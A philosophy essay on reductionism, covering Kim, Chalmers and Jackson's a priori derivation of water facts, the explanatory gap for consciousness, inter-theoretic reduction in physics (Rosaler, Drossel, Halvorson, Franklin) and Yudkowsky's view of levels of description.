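Kim's functional reduction applies a similar idea to properties in general. First, we might define an oxygen carrier as whatever picks up oxygen where it is plentiful and releases it in the tissues. Then we find what plays this role. In mammals it is haemoglobin, which holds oxygen at an iron atom. Some molluscs and arthropods use haemocyanin, which holds it between two copper atoms. Finally, we explain how each molecule picks up and releases oxygen.

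Nagel's model needs a bridge law to connect "oxygen carrier" with the vocabulary of chemistry, whereas on Kim's account the definition of "oxygen carrier" connects them. Once we know what haemocyanin does in an octopus, we can conclude without any further law that the octopus has an oxygen carrier, even though mammals use a different molecule. Kim thought that beliefs and desires would reduce in this way, because we identify them by what they do, but that the felt qualities of experience would not.

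### A complete description of the world

Kim's second and third steps take research. In *Conceptual Analysis and Reductive Explanation*, Chalmers and Jackson (2001) consider what someone could work out if physicists had finished their research. Let P be all the truths of microphysics, including its laws, and let M be an ordinary truth about nature, such as that water covers much of the planet. Chalmers and Jackson argue that an ideal reasoner who understood P and M could know, without further observation, that if P is true, M is true. They add three things to P to deal with obvious exceptions.

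| Part | What it describes | A truth that depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| P | The facts and laws of microphysics | The oceans contain H₂O |
| T | The absence of anything else ("that's all") | There are no angels |
| I | Who the reasoner is, and when | Life evolved in the past |
| Q | What every conscious experience is like | Ripe tomatoes are red |

P does not exclude angels, because a world could contain all the particles of ours and also an angel. The "that's all" clause, T, excludes them by specifying that our world is minimal, meaning roughly that it contains nothing beyond what the rest of the description requires. The locating facts, I, specify one's place in that world, like a "you are here" marker on a map.

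The truths about experience, Q, are a much larger addition. Chalmers and Jackson include them because we may need to know what colour experiences an object causes in order to know whether it is red. They also want to leave open, for now, whether physics implies the facts about consciousness. They claim that P, Q, T and I together imply ordinary truths about nature. They believe the claim extends to truths about money and other social matters, but they don't argue for this.

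### Working out that water is H₂O

Suppose the reasoner wants to know whether a glass contains water. She begins with P, which includes the position, velocity and mass of every particle in the glass. If the glass contains about 8.4 × 10²⁴ molecules of H₂O, each with a mass of about 3.0 × 10⁻²⁶ kilograms, she can add up the masses and get about a quarter of a kilogram. From the forces between the molecules she can calculate how the liquid flows and when it boils. So far she has only changed the scale of the description, which is still in the language of physics.

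Next she uses Q to find out how the liquid looks and tastes to people. She does the same for rivers, seas and clouds, and uses I to work out which of them are near her. She now knows that H₂O is the clear, drinkable liquid that falls as rain and fills the lakes around her. Since she has the concept of water, she can conclude that water is H₂O.

Kistler (2025), in *Can Reductive Explanations Be Constructed A Priori?*, sets out the rest of the derivation using an example of Jackson's, in which "watery" is short for the familiar properties of water:

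1. H₂O covers most of the Earth.
2. Water is the watery stuff that we are acquainted with.
3. H₂O is the watery stuff that we are acquainted with.
4. Therefore, water covers most of the Earth.

According to Chalmers and Jackson, the statements about H₂O follow from the complete description, and the reasoner knows the remaining premise because she has the concept.

Chemists discovered by experiment that water is H₂O, so it may seem odd to derive this a priori. Saul Kripke added to the puzzle by arguing that water could not have been anything else, even though nobody could have known this without investigation. Hilary Putnam imagined a planet, Twin Earth, where the liquid in the lakes looks and tastes like water but is made of a different chemical, XYZ. If Kripke is right, that liquid is not water. But before chemists analysed the liquid in our own lakes, it might for all anyone knew have turned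 out to be XYZ, and in that case water would have been XYZ. A person can work out this conditional a priori. The identity is a posteriori because she needs evidence to find out which liquid is in the lakes.

### Why no definition is needed

Philosophers have failed to find an exact definition of "water". Some water is undrinkable, and tea is mostly H₂O but isn't called water. Chalmers and Jackson reply that people can apply a concept correctly without being able to define it, and they support this with an example from Edmund Gettier's 1963 work on knowledge.

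In one of Gettier's cases, Smith has good reasons to believe that Jones owns a Ford. He infers that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona, though he has no idea where Brown is. Jones does not own a Ford, but Brown happens to be in Barcelona. Smith's belief is therefore true and justified, but most readers judge that it is not knowledge. They can reach this verdict without an experiment or a definition of knowledge. In the decades after Gettier, philosophers proposed definitions and refuted them with similar cases, because they trusted their verdicts about the cases more than any of the definitions.

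Chalmers and Jackson think that we apply "water" in the same way. If someone described a world in enough detail, without using the word, we could identify the water in it. No human could take in a description of every particle, but Chalmers and Jackson are asking what someone could know in principle. They imagine a person with a machine that stores P, calculates the large-scale facts and lets her have any of the experiences in Q. If she could discover where the water is by using this machine and thinking, she would need no other evidence.

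### Block and Stalnaker's objections

Block and Stalnaker (1999), in *Conceptual Analysis, Dualism, and the Explanatory Gap*, deny that ordinary truths follow a priori from physics. In one example, a woman who doesn't know that water is made of molecules receives a complete physical theory and a microphysical description of some boiling water. She still can't deduce that water is boiling, because for all she knows she lives on Twin Earth. Chalmers and Jackson agree that she can't, but point out that she lacks the locating facts, which their own complete description includes.

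Block and Stalnaker also object that the derivation seems to assume that only one substance plays the role of water. If "water" means the unique watery stuff around here, the reasoner must know that there is only one such stuff, which microphysics alone can't establish. Chalmers and Jackson reply that "water" doesn't mean this. If two different liquids filled the lakes in roughly equal amounts, we would say that there were two kinds of water, much as we did with jade when it turned out to be two different minerals.

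The problem is more serious in Block and Stalnaker's example of ghost heat. Suppose that every particle behaves as physicists believe, but a non-physical substance also does everything we associate with heat. Each effect of heat would then have two sufficient causes. They say that such a world would have two kinds of heat, so it would be false that heat is molecular motion. Physicists reject ghost heat because it is superfluous, which is an appeal to simplicity and not to the meaning of "heat". The same difficulty affects Lewis's argument, which needs neural state N to be the only state that plays the role of pain.

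Chalmers and Jackson doubt that the example is coherent, but answer that T excludes ghost heat anyway. Block and Stalnaker anticipated this and objected that "that's all" is not a claim of microphysics. Physicists can complete their textbooks without taking a position on whether anything non-physical exists. This is true, but Chalmers and Jackson claim only that ordinary truths follow once T is added, not that T is part of physics.

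### Is simplicity part of the derivation?

In their most general objection, Block and Stalnaker doubt that knowing a language is enough to know how its words apply to unexpected cases. Doctors once used "rheumatism" for what they took to be one disease. When they found several diseases behind the symptoms, they kept the word for the syndrome. Block and Stalnaker think we settle such questions by considerations such as simplicity and conservatism, the preference for changing our views as little as possible. When we judge imaginary cases from an armchair, we also rely on theories and methods we have absorbed from science.

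One possible reply is that a preference for simplicity is itself an a priori principle of good reasoning, so a derivation that used it would still be a priori. Chalmers and Jackson mainly argue instead that the derivation doesn't need simplicity. They agree that we need it to discover what the world is like, including that there is no ghost heat. But the reasoner starts with a complete description of the world, so she doesn't have to choose between theories that fit incomplete evidence.

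They also argue that no empirical belief is needed to justify the step from the description to a truth about water. An example is the belief that the world is fairly simple. We can also say what would count as water in an imaginary, extremely complicated world, where this belief would be false. If the belief still affects our judgement about that world, it can't justify that judgement and has only influenced which concept of water we acquired. If the belief affects our judgement only about simple worlds, the reasoner can learn from the description itself that the world is simple, and doesn't need to believe it beforehand.

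Chalmers and Jackson admit that some cases have no determinate answer. Before doctors learned about the different diseases, there may have been no fact about whether "rheumatism" referred to the syndrome or to the most common disease. On this view, the doctors made the word more precise and could reasonably have chosen the other meaning. This account is sensible, and it means that where our concept gives no answer, there is not yet a truth about rheumatism to derive.

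### Armchair knowledge from experience

In *H2O, 'Water', and Transparent Reduction*, Polger defends Block and Stalnaker. He grants that we can judge Gettier's story from the armchair and that the case of water is similar, but asks why the judgement must come from our concepts alone. Suppose a shop assistant explains what a pixel is while comparing two monitors. The customer learns the concept, and also learns that Samsung makes things with pixels. She can later use both from the armchair, but the fact about Samsung is not part of the concept.

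Polger also discusses Timothy Williamson's suggestion that we judge philosophical examples with the same general ability we use to judge what would happen in everyday situations. For example, we may think a friend would refuse an invitation because she is that sort of person, without being able to state a rule. Years of experience shape this ability, so if we use it to judge that Smith lacks knowledge, or that a certain liquid is water, our judgement may depend on experience even though we need no new observation.

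Polger is right that someone can know a thing from the armchair without knowing it by virtue of her concepts. But Chalmers and Jackson can allow that some a priori knowledge has another source, as Polger recognises, though he thinks this would commit them to more rationalism than they want. To refute their main claim, he needs to show that the judgement rests on experience. Williamson's suggestion is his best candidate because it appeals to a skill, whereas their argument about simplicity concerns beliefs that could be false in an imaginary world.

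Even so, the skill seems less important as the description becomes more complete. An experienced doctor can recognise measles from a brief account of a rash because she has learned which rashes usually go with the virus. If the account included every virus particle in the patient's body and what each was doing, she would no longer need that experience. Similarly, once the reasoner knows the composition, behaviour, history and appearance of everything in the lakes, it is hard to say what further fact she would need from experience to tell whether they contain water. This makes the a priori view plausible for water, though it doesn't prove that she needs no experience.

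### From particles to large objects

Kistler criticises an earlier stage of the derivation, the step from particles to large objects. He thinks that Chalmers and Jackson confuse reduction that finds what plays a role with reduction that explains the properties of a whole by those of its parts.

The transparency of water illustrates the difference. Water is transparent because it absorbs very little visible light, which is still a property of the whole body of water. To explain this property, physicists turn to the molecules, which absorb light only at energies that match the ways they can vibrate, rotate or rearrange their electrons. Kistler accepts that we can work out a priori that a property plays a role once we have descriptions of both. But he argues that we can only discover empirically how the parts produce the properties of the whole.

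Kistler's main evidence comes from the history of physics. Scientists studied heat as a property of large bodies long before Boltzmann and others derived laws of heat from molecular models in the 1870s. These derivations required concepts that do not apply to single molecules, such as an ensemble, an imagined collection of systems in different possible states. Chalmers and Jackson suggest that if deriving large-scale facts from small-scale ones requires additional physical principles, we can include them in P. Kistler objects that P would then no longer be purely microphysical.

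The history shows how people found these explanations, but it doesn't show what follows from a complete description. Physicists could not track each gas molecule, so they assumed that the molecules favoured no direction. The ideal reasoner knows every velocity, so she can add up the pushes on the wall without this assumption. She can also calculate how a thermometer in the gas would respond.

Kistler makes a stronger point when he says that nobody has carried out a derivation from purely microphysical premises. Chalmers and Jackson assume that P includes or implies the positions of all the particles. To simplify, they suggest adopting something like David Bohm's interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which particles always have definite positions. Many physicists reject this interpretation. If Hendry is right that the quantum description of a molecule's particles does not determine its structure,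 P will not imply that the lakes contain H₂O molecules, and the reasoner won't reach the question of what "water" means.

Schaffer (2017), in *The Ground Between the Gaps*, finds a philosophical difficulty at the same stage. He distinguishes the step from two hydrogen atoms and an oxygen atom to a molecule from the later step from H₂O to water. Philosophers who believe that particles never compose anything larger can accept every fact about the atoms and still deny that there is a molecule. Schaffer concludes that even this explanation needs a principle about how wholes depend on their parts.

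### What follows for consciousness?

The debate about water matters to philosophers mainly because of what it implies about consciousness. In *Materialism and Qualia* (1983), Joseph Levine compared "heat is the motion of molecules" with "pain is the firing of C-fibers", a type of nerve fibre. Once we know how the motion of molecules does everything we associate with heat, we understand why it is heat. Knowing what C-fibres do may explain why people in pain cry out and pull away, but not why the firing feels like anything. Levine called this the explanatory gap, and presented it as a limit on what we can explain, not as proof that pain is non-physical. He later changed the argument. According to Seeger's *The Reductive Explanation of Boiling Water in Levine’s Explanatory Gap Argument*, the earlier version treats reductive explanation as deduction and relies heavily on conceptual analysis.

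Chalmers concludes that physicalism is false. He thinks we can coherently imagine a world with the same physical facts as ours and no experience, so physical truths do not imply truths about experience a priori. He and Jackson both hold that physicalism requires this implication. Jackson once rejected physicalism too, arguing in 1982 that a scientist who knew every physical fact about colour vision, but had never seen colour, would learn something new when she first saw red. By the time Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews published *Phenomenal Concepts and Phenomenal Knowledge*, a review of essays on this argument, he had become a physicalist. He still believed that physicalism required truths about experience to be derivable a priori from physical truths, so he concluded that they must be. Lewis offers a way to derive them, since he holds that a state counts as pain because of its causal role.

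Block and Stalnaker reject the requirement. If no one can derive the facts about water a priori, yet water is physical, then failing to derive the facts about pain does not show that pain is non-physical. A physicalist can accept a posteriori that pain is identical to a brain state. Like other identity theorists, Block and Stalnaker add that identities don't have explanations.

Chalmers and Jackson answer with the example of Mark Twain. Someone who knew that Samuel Clemens wrote *Huckleberry Finn*, published it as "Mark Twain" and was the source of our use of that name could work out that Clemens was Twain. They say the same of genes and DNA. If nobody could work out from other facts that pain is a brain state, that identity would be unlike these. We would have to accept it without explanation, as dualists accept laws linking brain states to experience, and it would not explain pain the way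 chemists explain water.

Some physicalists accept that the identity of pain with C-fibre firing is unusual, but attribute this to our concepts. Foerster defends a version of this view, called the phenomenal concept strategy, in his dissertation. According to Papineau, we can refer to an experience by having it or recreating it in imagination. A description of C-fibres involves neither, so the brain state and the pain may seem different even if they are the same. He thinks this also explains why dualism appeals to people who have never heard the arguments for it. If he is right, the sense that something is missing is poor evidence for dualism. But these physicalists still can't derive the feeling of pain from the facts about C-fibres.

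A physicalist could instead say that the derivation exists and nobody has found it yet. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Heat vs. Motion* argues that Sadi Carnot, who studied heat engines in the 1820s, could have imagined a world where heat had nothing to do with motion, but Richard Feynman could not, because he knew how to derive the equations of heat from those of motion. Chalmers may be able to imagine brains without experience only because he, like Carnot, lacks the derivation. That possibility should make us cautious about what seems conceivable. But we know that a derivation of heat has to show that moving molecules melt ice, expand metals and so on. Nobody has said what a derivation of how pain feels would have to show, unless Lewis is right that pain's causal role is enough.

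### The premises are still empirical

Even if every truth about nature and the mind follows a priori from a complete physical description with T and I, Chalmers and Jackson accept that people can know that description only a posteriori. No experiment shows directly that there is nothing beyond what physicists have found, and people reject additions such as ghost heat partly because they are unnecessary. The parsimony that Lewis hoped to avoid appealing to is therefore still a reason to believe the premises.

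A dualist can agree that P, Q, T and I imply every ordinary truth, because Q includes truths about the experiences she believes to be non-physical. A reductionist has to leave out Q. But then T, the "that's all" clause, means that the world contains nothing beyond what the physical facts require, which is almost what she set out to establish. Jackson similarly defines physicalism as the claim that any minimal physical duplicate of our world would be a duplicate of it in every respect.

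Her reasons for believing T have to come from the evidence for closure and the record of reductive explanation, so they share the weaknesses of both. Kistler accepts this in *Unity of Science and Reduction*, where he treats physicalism as an empirical hypothesis justified by the success of science. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy likewise uses "scientific reduction" for claims that reductionists support with scientific evidence rather than with religious or metaphysical first principles.

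A priori reasoning might still refute reductionism. If physicalism requires truths about pain to follow from physical truths, and philosophers could show that they do not, then a single instance of pain would prove physicalism false.

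## Is reduction between physical theories a matter of mathematics or of empirical fact?

Chalmers and Jackson imagine a reasoner who starts with a finished physics. Actual physicists have several theories that each work well for some systems and badly for others, and they often claim that one reduces to another. On the usual view, Newton's mechanics reduces to special relativity, classical mechanics to quantum mechanics, and thermodynamics to statistical mechanics, which explains heat by the probable behaviour of very many molecules. Although these theories consist largely of equations, Rosaler argues in *Reduction as an A Posteriori Relation* that mathematics is not enough to determine whether the reductions succeed.

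### Formal and empirical approaches

A formal approach treats reduction as a relation between two mathematical structures, while an empirical approach treats it as a relation between two theories and the real systems that physicists use them to describe. Rosaler prefers the empirical approach because he thinks physicists usually want a reduction to establish domain subsumption, which requires the reducing theory to be at least as accurate as the reduced one wherever the reduced one works well.

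Domain subsumption is a weaker demand than Fodor's. It requires only an accurate lower-level model of each case, not a match between the kinds of the two theories, so multiple realisation is no obstacle to it. But it is not trivial, since Cartwright and Dupré deny that quantum mechanics covers everything that classical mechanics describes well.

The most common formal approach uses limits. Physicists sometimes arrange their theories at the corners of a cube, named after Matvei Bronstein, and move from one corner to another by letting a constant of nature go to zero or infinity. Quantum mechanics should turn into classical mechanics as Planck's constant ℏ goes to zero, and relativity should turn into Newton's mechanics as the speed of light c goes to infinity.

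Rosaler points out that these constants never change in any real system, and that the limits often produce nonsense if we take them literally. The basic equation of quantum mechanics is iℏ ∂ψ/∂t = Hψ, where ψ is a system's state and H represents its energy. Setting ℏ to zero leaves 0 = Hψ, which is not an equation of classical mechanics. Similarly, a light pulse with momentum p has energy pc, which grows without limit as c does.

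Defenders of limits usually reply that the limit concerns a ratio, such as v/c, which varies from one system to another. This makes better physical sense than varying c itself. But the ratio still belongs to the mathematics of the theory, and calculating what happens when it is small doesn't show how well either theory fits any real system.

### A shell at one kilometre per second

The relativistic formula for momentum differs from Newton's mv only by the factor

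γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²) ≈ 1 + v²/2c².

An artillery shell travelling at 1 kilometre per second has v/c ≈ 3.3 × 10⁻⁶, so γ exceeds 1 by about 5.6 × 10⁻¹². Over a range of 20 kilometres, a difference of that proportion is about a ten-thousandth of a millimetre.

So far this is pure mathematics. To find out whether relativity covers Newton's success with shells, we also need to know how accurate Newtonian predictions are. Suppose tests on a firing range show that Newtonian calculations, with an allowance for air resistance, predict where shells land to within 10 metres. (The figure is invented.) The relativistic prediction is within a ten-thousandth of a millimetre of the Newtonian one, so relativity covers this success for any practical purpose. If the tests had instead shown that Newtonian predictions were accurate to a billionth of a millimetre, relativity would have done worse than Newton's theory,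 even though the value of γ would have been the same.

Rosaler gives a general version of this condition. If the old theory's predictions are off by at most δ, and the new theory must be at least as accurate, then their predictions can differ by at most 2δ, since at worst they err in opposite directions. Physicists can calculate the difference mathematically but need measurements to find δ. A difference smaller than 2δ doesn't guarantee that the new theory is accurate enough, because it might err in the same direction as the old one and by more, so physicists still have to compare its predictions with real shells.

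He also imagines a world in which Newton's laws hold exactly at every speed. The equations of relativity would still approach Newton's at low speeds. But a particle at nine tenths of the speed of light would have momentum mv, and relativity would overestimate it by a factor of about 2.3. Newton's theory would succeed where relativity failed, so relativity would not subsume the domain of Newton's theory. Physicists know that we do not live in such a world because they have measured fast particles.

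Rosaler argues that these measurements are necessary even though relativity already implies that Newton's theory fails at high speeds. To rely on that implication alone would, according to Rosaler, beg the question by assuming that relativity is more accurate wherever the two theories disagree. Physicists do use newer theories to judge where older ones will fail, and they are justified in doing so because they have extensive evidence that the older theories break down where and how the newer ones imply.

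His second example is an alpha particle (a helium nucleus) moving through a magnetic field. Its path fits the classical equations well. In the quantum description, the particle's interactions with its surroundings suppress interference between its possible paths (decoherence) and keep its position and momentum narrowly defined. One can then prove that the particle will almost certainly stay close to the classical path for a certain time, after which the range of likely quantum paths becomes too wide. The proof doesn't show how long real alpha particles keep to the classical path. If they kept to it for longer than the quantum description allows, the reduction would fail even though the proof was correct.

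A claim of domain subsumption goes beyond its evidence, because nobody has tested every behaviour that Newton's theory or classical mechanics describes well. Melnyk's induction from rocks and plants to minds also goes beyond its evidence, but minds differ from rocks much more than the untested cases in physics differ from the tested ones. The claim may also be true for only some systems. Black holes seem to obey the laws of thermodynamics but may have no underlying statistical mechanics. If they have none, Rosaler would accept that thermodynamics reduces only partially.

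### Explaining why an old theory worked

Physicists can also use a reduction to explain the old theory's success. Robertson and Wilson (2022), in *Theoretical Relicts*, ask why Newton's mechanics still gets rockets to the Moon although it is false. They answer that its equations are very nearly those of relativity at speeds far below that of light, such as a rocket's. They call this horizontal reduction, because a newer theory takes over the subject matter of an older one. In vertical reduction, physicists derive a less detailed theory of a system from a more detailed one, such as the behaviour of a gas from the mechanics of its molecules.

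They argue that scientists can often reinterpret an old theory as a less detailed theory of the same world. First they restrict it to the systems for which it works, such as slow bodies. Then they treat it as a coarser description of those systems and not as a failed attempt at an exact one. The result is no longer false, because it no longer applies to fast particles or claims unlimited precision. Robertson and Wilson use this to decide which of the old theory's entities scientists should still believe in. Applied to ordinary three-dimensional space, which physicists no longer consider fundamental, the argument is roughly:

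1. Newton's mechanics, which describes bodies moving through space, succeeds for slow bodies.
2. Relativity explains this success, because its equations nearly match Newton's at low speeds.
3. Newton's mechanics, restricted to slow bodies, still gives the best explanation of some things that scientists want to explain.
4. Therefore, space is real, though not fundamental.

The mathematics and the measurements support the first two steps. The move to the conclusion is an inference to the best explanation, which the argument needs because a derivation alone doesn't settle which entities exist, as the case of phlogiston shows. Chemists can recover parts of the phlogiston theory from modern chemistry, and so explain why it had some success. But modern chemistry explains everything about burning at least as well, so Robertson and Wilson see no reason to bring phlogiston back.

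This inference is weaker than the explanation it builds on. Robertson and Wilson don't commit to an account of what makes one explanation better than another, and they allow that ease of calculation might count. If Newton's theory better explains why a footballer missed the goal only because people can do the calculations, that is poor evidence about what exists. Their second step doesn't have this problem, because if relativity implies that Newton's equations will work for slow bodies, it explains why they do, however hard relativity is to use.

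### The assumptions behind statistical mechanics

The success of thermodynamics is harder to explain. Suppose a partition confines a gas to the left half of a box. When someone removes the partition, the gas spreads through the box and never goes back. But the laws that govern the molecules work equally well in reverse. If every molecule retraced its path, the gas would gather in the left half again without breaking any law of mechanics. Physicists therefore have to start from laws that allow a gas to gather again and derive an equation in which gases only spread out.

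According to Robertson and Wilson, the derivation has to replace the tracking of individual molecules with a coarser description, which might record only how many molecules are in each region and roughly how fast they move. It also has to assume that the omitted details will not affect the coarser description later, and that the gas did not start in one of the unusual states from which it would bunch together. The first assumption cannot hold forever, because Henri Poincaré proved that an isolated system like this eventually returns very close to its earlier state. The derivation therefore holds only for shorter times.

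The unusual states are extremely rare. If each of 100 molecules is equally likely to be in either half of the box, the chance of finding all of them in the left half is about 1 in 10³⁰, and real gases contain far more molecules. But the laws of mechanics do not imply that the two halves are equally likely. Drossel (2019), in *Strong emergence in condensed matter physics*, complains that physicists who claim to derive randomness from deterministic laws have already assumed that the starting state is random.

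In *Ten reasons why a thermalized system cannot be described by a many-particle wave function* (2015), she strengthens the complaint by pointing out that the assumption fails for the past. Suppose someone has just removed a partition from a box, and the gas behind it has spread halfway into the empty part. If we assume that the molecules are in a typical state for such a gas, we can correctly calculate that the gas will spread further. But the same calculation run backwards implies that the gas was also more spread out a moment ago, when it was actually less spread out. So the assumption can't be a general principle for reasoning about large numbers of molecules. It is a claim about how gases start out, which people have learned from experience.

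This counts against the claim that thermodynamics follows from the laws of mechanics alone. It counts much less against ontological reductionism, because the starting state of a gas is a fact about its molecules, and a complete list of lower-level facts would include it.

### Does physics itself refute reductionism?

Drossel, a physicist at Darmstadt, goes further, arguing that solids, liquids and gases have properties that the quantum mechanics of their particles does not imply, and that they affect the particles that make them up. The cosmologist George Ellis defends similar views about solids and living things in *Emergence in Solid State Physics and Biology* (2020). Drossel and Ellis are probably in a minority. The review *Emergence* (2025) reports its author's impression that most physicists believe only in weak emergence, the view that a system can have new properties but the theory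 of its parts accounts for all of them.

One of Drossel's main sources is Anthony Leggett, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on superfluids. Leggett said that nobody had come close to deriving Ohm's law, which relates current to voltage, from microscopic principles without many extra assumptions that physicists would hardly have thought of if they had not known the answer in advance. He added that people "prove" Ohm's law quite generally and then find that superconductors don't obey it, because the proof contained an assumption that nobody had noticed.

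An extra assumption is not necessarily evidence of strong emergence, because some assumptions only shorten a calculation, and others, such as those about the starting state of a gas, state further facts about the parts. Drossel's case is stronger when the assumption contradicts quantum mechanics. Physicists often treat the molecules of a warm gas as compact packets, with a length scale of about 0.02 nanometres for nitrogen at room temperature. According to the quantum equations, such packets should spread out as they travel, and collisions should entangle them, so that no molecule has a state of its own. Drossel concludes that a real, random process, which the quantum equations do not describe, makes the packets compact again after each collision. In 2018, she and Ellis proposed that large warm bodies, which they call heat baths, are not quantum systems and cause the quantum systems they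 touch to settle into definite states.

Halvorson (2025), in *Fundamental Physics and Middle-Sized Dry Goods*, finds these arguments unconvincing. Some of them conclude that something doesn't exist because physicists can't know it. The chemist Walter Kohn said that the quantum state of more than about a thousand electrons is not a legitimate scientific concept, because nobody could calculate or record it accurately enough. Halvorson replies that a heat bath can have a quantum state even if nobody can find out what it is.

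He also argues that quantum mechanics contains no upper limit on size. The theory has a rule for combining the descriptions of two particles into one description of the pair, and physicists can apply the rule again for any number of particles. He thinks physicists can also specify which collections of particles count as heat baths, and that the behaviour of a heat bath is a special case of quantum behaviour. When physicists can't derive a phenomenon, he would first suspect that the current theory is false, that nobody has tried hard enough, or that we have described the phenomenon in terms that physics can't use. He compares inferring a new layer of reality from such a failure to arguing that God must be responsible for whatever scientists have not yet explained.

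Halvorson is right about Kohn's argument, but Rosaler's work reveals a weakness in Halvorson's own argument about size. The rule for combining particles is part of the mathematics of quantum mechanics, so it shows how to describe a heat bath in quantum terms, but not that the description is accurate. Halvorson admits that any reason to limit quantum mechanics would have to be empirical, but says he prefers "principled solutions". If reduction is domain subsumption, however, an empirical reason is what would settle the question.

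The evidence so far doesn't favour Ellis and Drossel. Experimenters keep finding quantum behaviour in larger objects, and Halvorson knows of no case, apart from measurements, in which dropping the usual quantum law of change gives a better description. Measurements are an important exception because the measurement problem is unsolved, and a collapse of the kind Ellis and Drossel propose might solve it. Halvorson objects that they would still have to explain what a particle is like before the collapse. Physics will not have refuted reductionism until someone finds a large system that clearly departs from quantum mechanics. But nobody has tested the quantum description of a warm gas molecule by molecule, so reductionism has not been fully confirmed for warm gases either.

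Halvorson thinks tables and people are as real as electrons, and he is not defending reductionism for its own sake. He believes, though he admits he can't prove it, that no description of the world that leaves out tables and people would be useful to human beings.

### Has the demand for rigour got in the way?

In *Against Rigour*, Franklin (2026) blames some of these disputes on philosophers' desire for a formal test for reduction. He thinks they end up arguing about whether a case passes the test and neglect what they wanted to understand.

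One of his examples is the abrupt change when water boils or a magnet flips. In thermodynamics, physicists represent such a change by a break in the slope of a quantity called the free energy. In statistical mechanics, they calculate the free energy from a sum of smooth functions, and the result is also smooth for any finite number of molecules. The break appears only if the number of molecules is infinite, but any real sample has a finite number. The philosopher Robert Batterman and others concluded that Nagel's kind of reduction fails here.

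A toy magnet shows how a reductionist can respond. Suppose its N atoms must all point the same way, either up or down. If x is the magnetic energy of one atom in an upward field divided by the thermal energy kT, the average magnetisation is tanh(Nx), an S-shaped curve running from −1 (all down) to +1 (all up). In a weak field with x = 0.001, a magnet of 100 atoms has an average magnetisation of only about 0.1, while one of 10,000 atoms has an average above 0.99999. The curve is smooth for every finite N, but for a magnet large enough to hold, it is so steep around zero field that it looks like a jump.

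Jeremy Butterfield made this point about more realistic magnets, and Sorin Bangu added that no measurement could distinguish a true jump from a steep enough slope. Domain subsumption requires only this, because the thermodynamic description is confirmed only to within some margin of error. Franklin thinks Butterfield's explanation is the important part, although someone still has to extend it to liquids and gases in detail. But Butterfield also presented it as a Nagelian reduction, with a bridge law that contains the infinite limit. That moved the debate to whether such a bridge law is allowed, and it could not persuade anyone who already objected to the infinite limit.

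Franklin makes a similar criticism of Benjamin Feintzeig, who answered Rosaler with a rigorous account of how quantum mechanics approaches classical mechanics as ℏ goes to zero. Franklin accepts that the mathematics shows a continuity between the two theories, but argues that it doesn't show which real systems behave classically. Large size is not enough to make a system behave classically, since experimenters have observed quantum interference in molecules with more than 25,000 times the mass of a hydrogen atom. To explain why a system behaves classically, physicists have to calculate case by case how its surroundings suppress interference.

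He would replace the formal tests with a looser aim. When a phenomenon seems inexplicable in more fundamental terms, he thinks philosophers and physicists should try to explain it in those terms, and that reductionism is true if every such phenomenon can be explained this way. He also doubts that bridge laws are always available. Physicists use phonons, which are units of vibration, to explain how some crystals store heat. They can derive phonons from the behaviour of the atoms, but no atom or group of atoms in the crystal is a phonon. A defender of Nagel could reply that "there are phonons of this kind if and only if the whole crystal vibrates in this way" is a bridge law, since Nagel never required each higher-level thing to match a particular group of parts.

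Franklin makes a good case that no single formal model captures every successful reduction. But under his looser standard, people can think they have closed a gap when they haven't. The physicists Leggett describes thought they had explained why all conductors obey Ohm's law. If they had written out every premise, as Nagel's model requires, they would have had a better chance of noticing the one that superconductors violate.

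## Does reductionism presuppose a single true level of description?

If quantum mechanics is more basic than thermodynamics, the lowest-level description of the world may seem to be the true one and the others only convenient. Yudkowsky (2008) defends a similar view in the well-known *Reductionism*, arguing that levels belong to our descriptions and not to the world.

Yudkowsky's main example is a Boeing 747. An engineer's computer model of the plane represents wings, lift and airflow, and may contain nothing that stands for a quark. The plane does contain quarks, but the engineer leaves them out because no computer could store them all. Yudkowsky compares the model to a map and the plane to the territory, and a map's scale is a fact about the map. A complete description of the particle fields and forces would not mention wings, but someone who studied it could work out where they were. He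 thinks people who believe the plane itself has several levels commit the mind projection fallacy by mistaking a feature of their own thinking for a feature of the world.

He also describes meeting a man who claimed to have been a naval gunner. The man believed that relativity gives the wrong answer for artillery shells, because Newton's laws govern things moving at that speed. Yudkowsky replied that relativity might take too long to calculate but would always be more accurate. The same laws of nature apply to a shell at any speed.

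Yudkowsky concludes that reductionism is less a positive belief than the absence of a confusion, but it still needs evidence. He writes that physics has only the most basic level "as far as we can tell", which is a claim about what physicists have found so far. His claim that a particle-level model of the 747 would predict its flight better than an aerodynamic one is also empirical. Nobody has built such a model, so this claim that particle physics subsumes aerodynamics goes beyond what has been tested.

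The two examples also involve different kinds of levels. A commenter called RogerS, replying to *Reductionism*, pointed out that the gunner was wrong about levels of approximation, while wings and quarks differ in level of aggregation. Newton's formula for momentum is slightly wrong for every moving shell, but the statement that a 747 has two wings has no such error, so the flaw in the gunner's physics is no reason to doubt that planes have wings.

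### What observation could count against it?

The economist Robin Hanson put the chance that Yudkowsky was wrong below 1 per cent. Another commenter, Perplexed, asked what observation could raise that figure to 80 per cent. Perplexed thought reductionism was a good heuristic for directing research rather than a hypothesis about the world, and later wondered whether it was only a convention about maps. A third commenter, ata, answered that physicists might discover fundamental laws that refer to non-fundamental objects, or find that the gunner was right about shells.

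A commenter called kremlin made this more precise with Conway's Game of Life, a computer program in which each cell of a grid is on or off. *The Existence of Software* gives the rule. At each tick, a cell that is on stays on if two or three of its eight neighbours are on, and otherwise turns off. A cell that is off turns on if exactly three neighbours are on. Suppose three cells in a horizontal row are on, and all the cells around them are off. The middle cell has two neighbours that are on, so it stays on. Each end cell has only one, so it turns off. The cells just above and below the middle one each have three, so they turn on. The horizontal bar is now vertical, and at the next tick it becomes horizontal again.

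The program contains no rule about bars. Kremlin suggested that reductionism would be false of the game if the program did contain rules for large patterns that overrode the rule for cells. For example, an extra rule might keep every bar of three cells still. Someone who could see only the screen could find evidence for this rule, because bars would stay the same while other cells followed the ordinary rule. Broad expected to find laws of roughly this kind in chemistry.

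Yudkowsky replies in *Excluding the Supernatural* by asking what we would observe if a 747 had a fundamental existence apart from its quarks. If nobody can say, he argues, then logic rather than observation rules the idea out. He expects that any separate law we tried to add for planes would join the other laws in a single list of fundamental things and their interactions. The extra rule about bars would likewise be another basic rule.

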